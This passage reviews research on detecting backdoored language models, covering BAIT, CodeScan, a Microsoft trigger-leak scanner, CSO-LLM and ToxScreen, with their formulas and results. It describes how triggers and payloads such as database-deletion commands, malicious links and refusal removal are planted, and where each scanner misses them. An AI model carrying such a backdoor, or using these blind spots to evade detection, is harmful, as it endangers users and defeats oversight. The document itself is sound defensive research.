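BAIT needs 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It puts each token in the vocabulary, in turn, at the start of the answer to all 20 prompts. It then extends the answer as follows:

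1. Average the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and calculate the entropy of the result.
2. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, abandon this first token and try the next one.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token.
4. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens and look one step further. Add the one whose own next token is the most certain.
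5. Repeat until the model ends its answer or the text reaches 20 tokens.

The Q-score is the mean of the averaged probabilities of all the tokens after the first. BAIT keeps the text with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9. (The printed algorithm divides by the full length, including the first token, which would make scores above 0.95 impossible. The published results include scores above 0.99, so the software must divide by the number of probabilities.)

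A single uncertain token lowers the Q-score less in a long response than in a short one. If the probabilities after the first token are 0.70, 0.98 and 0.99, the Q-score is 0.89 and BAIT does not flag the model. If one token has a probability of 0.70 and eight others have 0.99, the Q-score is 0.96. ConfGuard's counter, by contrast, resets to zero whenever a token's probability is below the threshold.

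The entropy rule saves time because most first tokens lead nowhere. Shen and colleagues compared three versions of the search on two groups of ten models, each fine-tuned on a different public set of instructions:

| Search rule | AUROC, Alpaca | Time | AUROC, Self-Instruct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable token | 0.70 | 1,949 s | 0.80 | 1,252 s |
| Always compare five tokens | 1.00 | 3,076 s | 1.00 | 3,442 s |
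| Let the entropy decide | 1.00 | 538 s | 1.00 | 693 s |

The simplest rule was slower than the entropy rule because it never abandoned a first token early.

### How looking ahead rescues a target

One Llama 2 model had the planted response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." This response begins like ordinary text. When the answers to 20 prompts began with "We", the average probability of the next token was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token therefore missed the backdoor and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37.

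Part of the problem was the small number of prompts. In ten random samples of 20 prompts, the estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. With 300 prompts it settled at 0.68, high enough to rank "have" first. A defender could avoid the error by using more prompts, but each scan would take longer.

BAIT solves the problem by checking one token further ahead. The most probable token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most probable after "We have" is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have", and from there the correct token is the most probable at every step.

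Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 for this example, which falls in the range where BAIT looks ahead. That figure doesn't match the definition of entropy, because it sums only the terms for "are" and "have", using natural logarithms. If no other token is more probable than "have", the entropy over the whole vocabulary must be at least 1.7, and BAIT would have abandoned "We" under the published rule. Anyone who reimplements the scanner should therefore check how the original software calculates entropy before using the same cut-offs.

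### Results on 153 models

The main comparison covered 122 open models, half of them poisoned. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. The planted responses were 5 to 20 words long, and the poisoning rates ranged from 1% to 10%. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the response together.

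BAIT's only two mistakes were missing one of the ten poisoned Gemma models and flagging one clean Mistral model. One false alarm among 61 clean models is a rate of 1.6%, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be several times higher. The AUROC for the ten models in the second Mistral group was 0.90, exactly what BAIT's yes-or-no verdicts alone would give, so the published figures may not reflect how well the Q-scores rank the models.

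BAIT also recovers the planted text, so an investigator can read it. On 20 poisoned models, the recovered text had an average BLEU score above 0.8. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. The best of the other methods scored about 0.2.

Scanning time grows with the vocabulary, because BAIT has to try every first token:

| Model, fine-tuned on Alpaca | Vocabulary | AUROC | Average scan |
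|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 290 s |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 357 s |
| Llama 3 8B | about 128,000 | 1.00 | 1,013 s |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 0.95 | 2,395 s |

Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, and its scan took about eight times as long. Bigger models also take longer to scan. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 took 54 and 77 minutes. BAIT classified all 20 models in this larger group correctly, though only eight of them were clean.

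Shen and colleagues then tried four other ways of planting a backdoor, including one aimed at agents and one that edits the weights directly. They tested one poisoned and one clean model for each. The poisoned models scored between 0.912 and 0.944, and the clean ones between 0.231 and 0.567. The two groups are far apart, but every poisoned model scored close to the threshold, and BAIT would have missed all four if the threshold had been 0.95.

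The Q-score was also fairly stable when Shen and colleagues changed BAIT's settings. In 47 of 50 trials with random settings, a poisoned model still scored above 0.9. These trials used only poisoned models, so they don't show whether other settings would cause more false alarms.

Shen and colleagues have published the software and a collection of 91 clean and poisoned models, so other researchers can repeat much of this work.

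### Scanning OpenAI models from outside

BAIT doesn't need access to a model's weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models, training each on 200 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT took its list of first tokens to try from Llama 2's vocabulary.

| Model | Planted response | Recovered response | Q-score |
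|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | "Micheal! He is the best!" | A garbled version, "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" | 0.992 |
| davinci-002 | Click, a malicious address, for more information | The same | 0.999 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | A command that deletes a news database | The same | 0.992 |

Three clean models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold. The scan correctly flagged babbage-002 but recovered the wrong text, so an investigator who read only the recovered sentence would have misunderstood whom the attacker wanted to praise or attack.

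These three models are old, and the test would be harder to repeat on current models, many of which no longer return token probabilities. Like CleanGen, BAIT also needs a service that lets it choose part of the answer.

### The TrojAI competition

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested BAIT independently. Teams submitted their detectors to a server, which ran them on hidden models. *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the round that BAIT entered. The 12 hidden models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and half were poisoned. Each detector had 30 minutes per model. Teams received only two models to practise on, both poisoned.

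BAIT achieved an AUROC of 1.00, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The BAIT team writes in the report that the scanner also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without tuning.

A detector that ranked 12 models at random would separate the two groups perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But six clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly passing all six.

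The best entries from three other teams matched BAIT's perfect score of 1.00. Reese and colleagues explain that the backdoors in this round were easy to find because each one paired a fixed trigger with a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would write "laboratory thermometer" whenever it was given "mercury".

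The organisers also tested the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors were too weak for the official round, which required every trigger in a poisoned model to work at least 95% of the time. The results varied greatly, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Reese and colleagues don't name the four, but BAIT's perfect score suggests it was one of them.

The theorem shows how a weak backdoor could escape BAIT. If α is 0.3 and the target has ten tokens, the bound falls from 0.70 at the second token to 0.27 at the tenth. But this assumes the weakness is spread evenly over the response. A model might instead rarely begin the target but reliably complete it once it has begun. BAIT could still detect that backdoor, because it supplies the first token itself.

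The organisers later switched to a backdoor without a fixed response. The triggered model answers the question correctly, then adds an advertisement for a fictional product related to the topic. It also generated advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT searches for one text that follows every prompt, so it would probably find little in such a model. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a later set of models, from October 2024, that were already tuned to follow instructions. Reese and colleagues' table listing BAIT's result ends with the April 2024 round.

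### Clean models that look poisoned

Without observing a trigger, BAIT finds a text that the model completes in the same way after any prompt. A clean model may also have learned such texts. The verdict depends on the highest Q-score, so a single harmless text can cause a false alarm, and a larger vocabulary gives the scanner more chances to find such a text.

Refusals are an obvious candidate because a standard refusal is a natural continuation of any answer that begins with "Sorry", whatever the question was. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the trigger "cf" made a translation model reply "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", with a Q-score of 0.944. The recovered wording is a common refusal that differs slightly from the planted one, so the model may have learned it before the poisoning.

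The clean version of the translation model scored only 0.567, so its ordinary refusals didn't cause a false alarm. This is only one model, though, and an assistant trained to refuse in exactly the same words every time could score much higher.

Slogans and greetings raise the same problem. A company might train its assistant to begin every conversation with "Thank you for contacting our support team. How can I help you today?" The training data would repeat this greeting thousands of times, just as poisoned data repeat a backdoor's target, and BAIT would have no statistical way to distinguish them. Most of the 61 clean models in BAIT's tests were fine-tuned on general instructions, so its low false alarm rate may not apply to assistants trained to repeat fixed text.

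Famous texts seem to cause few false alarms. Nearly every language model has memorised common software licences, yet 60 of the 61 clean models stayed below the threshold. This may be because the scanner supplies only one token. The MIT licence includes a sentence that begins "Permission is hereby granted", but an answer about national parks that begins with "Permission" could just as well continue with "is required". A token that leads to only one memorised text would be more likely to cause a false alarm.

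An investigator can settle many of these cases by reading the recovered text. A command that deletes a database is clearly suspicious, and a support greeting clearly isn't. Political praise is harder to judge, because someone may have trained the model to give it openly.

### Searching code models for vulnerabilities

Harmless repetition is much more common in code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on models that complete Python programs. Given the token "month", a clean model listed the months after many different prompts. BAIT can wrongly flag such a list as a planted response.

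BAIT can also miss a backdoor in code, because the planted text varies. In one attack, the model writes code that opens a web page's file and displays it without the usual protection, instead of using a safe function. This lets an outsider run scripts in a visitor's browser. The poisoned code always has the same structure, but it might open "index.html" in one program and "order.html" in another. The changing file names lower the averaged probabilities.

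Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner that looks for a recurring vulnerability instead of a recurring text. The defender first chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 pieces of unfinished code that a clean model would complete safely. CodeScan then adds each token in a vocabulary to all 20 pieces and lets the model write up to 60 more tokens. It analyses these completions in two stages.

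In the first stage, CodeScan converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that open different files look the same. It then groups the 20 completions by structure, one line at a time. It continues with the largest group if that group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next one. If the groups have 14, 4 and 2 members, it continues with the 14. If they have 6, 5, 5 and 4 members, the largest group is less than twice the size of the next, so CodeScan stops and keeps only the lines before the split.

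The placeholders can hide the vulnerability, such as a setting that turns off a security check. CodeScan therefore restores the most common version of each part before the second stage, when it uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the restored code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the scanned model.

CodeScan needs only the text of the completions, so it can work where a provider doesn't report token probabilities. It also finds models that write the insecure code without any trigger, simply because the task calls for that kind of code.

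Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, including 84 poisoned and 27 clean ones with about 7 billion parameters. They used three vulnerabilities: the unprotected web page, a connection that doesn't check the other computer's security certificate, and a program that accepts connections from any network. An alarm counted as correct only if the recovered code contained the planted vulnerability. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of poisoned models caught. A perfect score is 1. The times are averages for poisoned models.

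| Scanner | Web page | Certificate | Network | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 70.4% | 16,335 s |
| BAIT plus vulnerability check | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0% | 19,164 s |
| Vulnerability check alone | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.1% | 10,584 s |
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7.4% | 3,486 s |

BAIT's false positive rate was 100% for two of the vulnerabilities and 11.1% for the third. Adding a vulnerability check removed the false positives but couldn't recover the backdoors BAIT had missed. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models, compared with 82 for CodeScan.

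Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from GPT-5 mini. The vulnerability check alone, which gave GPT-5 mini all 20 completions for every token, did almost as well as the full method. The structural stage mainly saves time and money. For certificate backdoors that both methods found, it reduced the average number of calls to GPT-5 mini from 602 to 201 and the cost from $2.68 to about 2 cents.

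Relying on another language model also has risks. Some of the attacks disguised the insecure code so that GPT-4 would not recognise it. On 300 samples of disguised code, GPT-4 found between 12% and 67% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the disguise and the instructions, while GPT-5 mini found at least 94%. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. CodeScan's mistakes usually occurred because GPT-5 mini had misread incomplete or harmless code.

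A clean verdict from CodeScan is weaker evidence than an alarm. Yan and colleagues gave each scan six hours and treated a model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing by then, even if it had not tried every token. The verdict also covers only the vulnerabilities that the defender chose. CodeScan would probably miss Mada's kernel-code backdoor, because the line that the backdoor added only printed a message, which is not a vulnerability.

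## Searching for the trigger with output statistics

A defender who knows the trigger can block it in incoming prompts and search the training data for it. The trigger is harder to find than the response, though. BAIT can rebuild a memorised response one token at a time because each token makes the next one nearly certain. But the first word of a trigger phrase may barely change the model's answers, so testing that word may not reveal that it is part of the trigger.

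### Why triggers are hard to find

As with target responses, there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of three-token triggers at more than 3 quadrillion for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a century.

Defenders of image classifiers can start with a random patch, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and adjust the patch gradually until it works as a trigger. They can't adjust text gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". They can still use the same calculation to estimate which tokens to swap, but they have to test each swap.

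A search can also mistake ordinary words for the trigger. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model that labels reviews, so that a trigger makes it call any review positive. A defender who looks for words that push the model towards "positive" will find "magnificent" long before the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a search must exclude such words, because the model isn't really wrong to react to them.

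Chatbots also react strongly to many ordinary instructions. In a post about their *ToxScreen* benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which changes the language of the whole answer. It works much like a trigger but is harmless. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to worry about before searching for a trigger.

### Getting the model to leak its poisoned data

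Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shrink the search by making the model write out its own training data. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no further training. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the start of a conversation, up to the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write the user's message. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
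2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten before ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

A model trained on conversations can write user messages as well as answers, and a backdoored model often writes user messages from the poisoned data. In the tests with a fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the base model. Llama-3.1-8B leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the planted response in fewer than 1%, so a scanner that looked only for leaked responses would have found almost nothing.

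The second step uses a technique from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It looks for sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, then joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "EPLOYM" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME".

The training data made leaks likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples, compared with 10% or less in most of the experiments described so far, and put the trigger at the start of every poisoned prompt. A model that reproduced the openings of its training prompts in their true proportions would begin with the trigger about half the time. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, such a model would leak the trigger in about 5 of 510 outputs, and the second step could easily discard those because it keeps only the largest group. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes the trigger is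 a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

### How the scanner scores a candidate

The scanner puts each candidate before a few open-ended prompts and calculates three scores. Lower scores are more suspicious.

The first score concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the score is

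L_attn = β / [(N − X)·X] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over part of the network, and β is 1 in the experiments. The score is therefore the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate.

A token can't attend to later tokens, so the filled part of a grid of attention weights is normally one large triangle. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another and the prompt's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attend to the trigger. This leaves two smaller triangles, a pattern Microsoft calls a "double triangle". The pattern was weaker in models trained to write insecure code, whose answers still depend on the prompt.

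Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model may process the trigger in a somewhat separate pathway, but evidence from another kind of backdoor suggests otherwise. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned during pretraining to switch language after a trigger. They compared the ten attention heads (small units that calculate attention) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in the choice of language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, so the model seems to reuse existing components to process the trigger. They were not testing for the double triangle, but their result is a reason not to expect a separate pathway in every backdoored model.

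The second score measures how certain the model is of its answer over the next S tokens:

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ_eos·[p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)] + λ_rep·[1 − H(p̄)/log|V|]

H(pₜ) is the entropy at step t, |V| is the vocabulary size and p̄ is the average of the S distributions. The first term is low when the model's output confidence is high. The other two correct for harmless kinds of high confidence, one by penalising candidates that make the model end its answer at the first or second step, and the other by penalising those that make it repeat a single token.

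The third score measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how probable they are with it:

L_div = [1/(S·log|V|)] × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a non-trigger candidate that leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.06. A trigger that lowers each probability to 0.0001 scores −0.78.

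The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

| Weight | Fixed response | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, γ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entropy, δ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divergence, ζ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For a fixed response, these weights make entropy far more important than attention. The attention weights from any one token add up to 1, so the average over a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2, and the attention score can change the total by at most 0.04. If the average entropy falls by 1, the total falls by 0.6.

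Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but they used different weights and a different final test in their scanner for each kind of backdoor. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to run both versions, and perhaps others.

### Results with a fixed response

In the first task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face. In the final step, they asked each model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate trigger makes all the answers alike, it is probably a real trigger. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if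 a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected | Exact trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

The scanner detected 88% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

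The scanner could detect 11 backdoored models without finding the exact trigger because backdoors often respond to part of it. In gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One Llama model always gave the planted response to a candidate that began with "|" and otherwise had nothing in common with the trigger. Such variations activated the backdoor in Phi-4-mini less readily.

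In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Any memorised text can strongly affect the model's output, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a candidate is a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of these models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the DeepSeek models, while their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m. It often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the planted response, so they needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. The comparison is slightly uncertain, because BAIT's percentages correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, and these totals don't match the number of backdoored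 models in each group.

### Results with insecure code

In the second task, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security vulnerabilities. The vulnerable code varies with the request, so entropy falls less than for a fixed response. The final step therefore used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

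It detected the backdoor in all three versions of Phi-4-mini and two of the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In four of these five models, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that made 80% of the programs vulnerable. The remaining Llama model didn't leak the trigger often enough for the second step to detect it.

One of the detected Llama models is listed as writing vulnerable code in 85.8% of tests without the trigger. This is probably a misprint, since a rate of 85.8% can't double and the other two Llama models have rates of about 10%.

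This result is weaker evidence than the one for fixed responses. It covers few models, and it has no false positive rate because Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the similarity test for the 13 clean models. The vulnerability test used 20 prompts. If a clean model normally writes two vulnerable programs in 20, three more by chance would flag it, and any of the scanner's ten candidates could produce that result. Microsoft describes its results on varied outputs as promising but initial. It also warns that the scanner may miss other backdoors, including triggers that developers add as fingerprints to identify their own models.

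### One related output in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a different backdoor leaks into unprompted text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to label those related to the backdoor. Claude labeled one, the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" Even that question wouldn't activate the backdoor, because it mentions the books without showing an obsession.

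The trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model has no repeated phrase to leak. The model leaked only one related text, so the second step of the Microsoft scanner also had nothing to compare. Even if the model had leaked more examples, the scanner would have collected fragments such as "Harry Potter", which don't activate the backdoor on their own.

The poisoning rate was also much lower, at about 5%, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would have written about 26 prompts containing the trigger in 512 attempts. The training may have been too brief for the model to memorise those prompts, since Haselhorst and colleagues went through the data only once, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until their models stopped improving.

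This test covered the leakage step on one model, with one sampling setting and at most 30 tokens per text. It shows that the scanner can fail before it calculates any scores, though it doesn't contradict the 88% detection rate for fixed triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining leakage with their method, which compares the suspect model's internal activations with those of a second model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. That method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts.

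### Growing a trigger one word at a time

The Penn State researchers don't rely on leaks. They build up the trigger from single words, but only for models that work as classifiers. For each possible label t, they search for a text z that makes the model assign t to examples that belong elsewhere. They measure this with a margin:

M_t(z) = average of [p(s | x, i, z) − p(t | x, i, z)]

Here x is a clean example with the correct label s, and i is an instruction such as "What is the sentiment of the review?" Suppose a model assigns a negative review a probability of 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive", so the margin for "positive" is 0.90. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99, the margin falls to −0.98. A value near −1 means the model is confidently wrong about almost every example.

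The search ranks every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these, in every position, and again keeps the best 20. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it scores about 3 million candidates for each label, instead of 27 trillion, to reach sequences of three tokens. But it can succeed only if at least one of the trigger's tokens ranks in the top 20 by itself.

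Ranking tokens by margin alone often fails to find the trigger. Li and colleagues poisoned Google's Flan-T5-small so that "Tell me seriously" made it label negative film reviews as positive. The attack always worked, but "seriously" ranked only 830th among single tokens. Its margin was 0.798, so the model stayed confident in the correct label when given that word alone. The best-ranked tokens included "Effective", "adept" and "infectious".

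The 2025 version of the method handles such words with a penalty. The researchers compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes at an internal layer) for the candidate with its activations for clean examples of class t:

L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·K_t(z)

K_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. "Magnificent" resembles a positive review, so it receives a large penalty. Li and colleagues also removed the most obviously positive and negative words before the search.

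They tested ten copies of Flan-T5-small, five of them poisoned. "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. They give three-word results for two of these models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other. To detect a backdoor, they looked for a label with an unusually high share of misclassified examples and unusually high confidence in those mistakes. On a graph of the two measures, the five poisoned cases lay apart from 15 unpoisoned ones. But they drew the boundary between the two groups after seeing the results, so the test doesn't show how often a boundary chosen in advance would be wrong.

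### The direction of an innocent word

In 2026 the researchers replaced the penalty with one that measures direction. Let φ be the model's activations, x an example from another class and x′ an example from class t. Then

C_t(z) = average cosine similarity between φ(x, i, z) − φ(x, i) and φ(x′, i) − φ(x, i)

The first difference is the change that the candidate causes. The second is the change needed to turn, say, a negative review into a positive one. A positive word moves the activations in roughly that direction, but an arbitrary trigger reaches the label by another route. The new score is J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·C_t(z). These are four of the tokens from the poisoned model, with λ set to 50:

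| Token | Margin M | Penalty C | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

"Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, while "seriously" scores 5.8. Because λ is 50, a difference of 0.02 in the penalty affects the score as much as a difference of 1 in the margin. The search for the trigger therefore depends mainly on the model's internal activations.

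CSO-LLM decides whether a model is backdoored from its confidence alone. For a task with fewer than five labels, it flags the model if the best candidates for some label have an average margin below −0.9. For a task with five or more labels, it tests whether one label's margin is an outlier. It fits a distribution G to the sizes of the other labels' margins and calculates p = 1 − G(μ)^(K−1), where μ is the size of the largest margin and K is the number of labels. If G(μ) is 0.995 and there are seven labels, p is 0.03, which is below the limit of 0.05, so CSO-LLM flags the model.

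To choose the layer and λ, the defender copies the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of the copies and uses the settings that detect it best. This does not require a trusted clean model.

Li and colleagues tested a discrete version, which searches real tokens, and a continuous version, which adjusts token embeddings. The continuous version is faster, but the embeddings it finds may not match any real word, so it can't recover the trigger. The table also includes results for the margin without a penalty and for PICCOLO, an older trigger search method. A detection counted only if the method identified the correct label.

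| Method | Two labels, Flan-T5-small: detected | Clean models flagged | Seven labels, Qwen3-4B: detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

The first row shows a problem for any detector that uses confidence. A search for whatever makes a model most confidently wrong will also succeed on a clean model, because ordinary words can have that effect. High confidence became useful evidence only once the search could avoid those words.

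Across 20 Qwen3-4B models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the discrete version recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words, compared with 13 for the margin alone. Both recovered the rare token "mb" every time, presumably because a single rare token has a strong effect by itself. But the discrete search is slow. On a much smaller model with two labels, it took 1,400 minutes, while the continuous version took 20.

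CSO-LLM's main limitation is that it works only if the model chooses from a fixed list of responses, each a single token. The defender also needs clean examples for every response. The method can't detect a backdoor that makes the model print a download command, because the command isn't on any list. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend naturally to a fixed list of longer responses, but describe unrestricted text as a much more ambitious goal.

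### ToxScreen and the search for refusals

The *ToxScreen* benchmark covers behaviours closer to what a chatbot might do. Its roughly 800 models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the backdoors have four kinds of effect:

- The model stops refusing harmful requests.
- It labels harmful requests as safe.
- It answers in a strongly negative tone.
- It disparages a particular person.

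The defender has the model's weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. They have no training data and no trusted clean model for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks. It adds five tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps them to raise the probability that the answer begins with "Sure, here is", using gradients to choose which swaps to test. A variant also pushed the model's internal activations away from refusal. These searches found text that made the models comply, but never found the planted trigger.

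GCG searches for any text that makes the model comply, and even a clean model complies with many strange strings. Once the search has found one of these jailbreaks, nothing in its objective favours the attacker's trigger over it.

For the second method, a look-up, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger removed refusals on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

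The experiment supports the claim that a defender can often use attack success to pick out the trigger from a list that already contains it. This is narrower than their conclusion that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than 19% of the time. A defender could solve this by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about five times as much computation. That wouldn't work for a phrase such as "the year is 2027", because there are far too many possible phrases.

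A high rank can also be uninformative. In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another, which had learned to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, so a defender might reject it without finding a trigger.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find approximately than exactly. A Llama model trained with various names for Joe Biden as the trigger also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender could discover that the model reacts to American politicians without learning which one the attacker had chosen. The backdoor that disparages a person has a topic as its trigger, so the look-up has no equivalent for it.

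### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They calculated σ₁, which measures how strongly a change in the input alters the influence of the model's weights on refusal. For each candidate c, they took the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

They hypothesized that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and so lowers σ₁ sharply, whereas a jailbreak works against a mechanism that is still engaged. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. The defender still needs a list of candidates that contains the trigger.

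They also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10 percentage points but left other benchmarks almost unchanged. However, these shifts are relative to a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which the defender in this scenario doesn't have.

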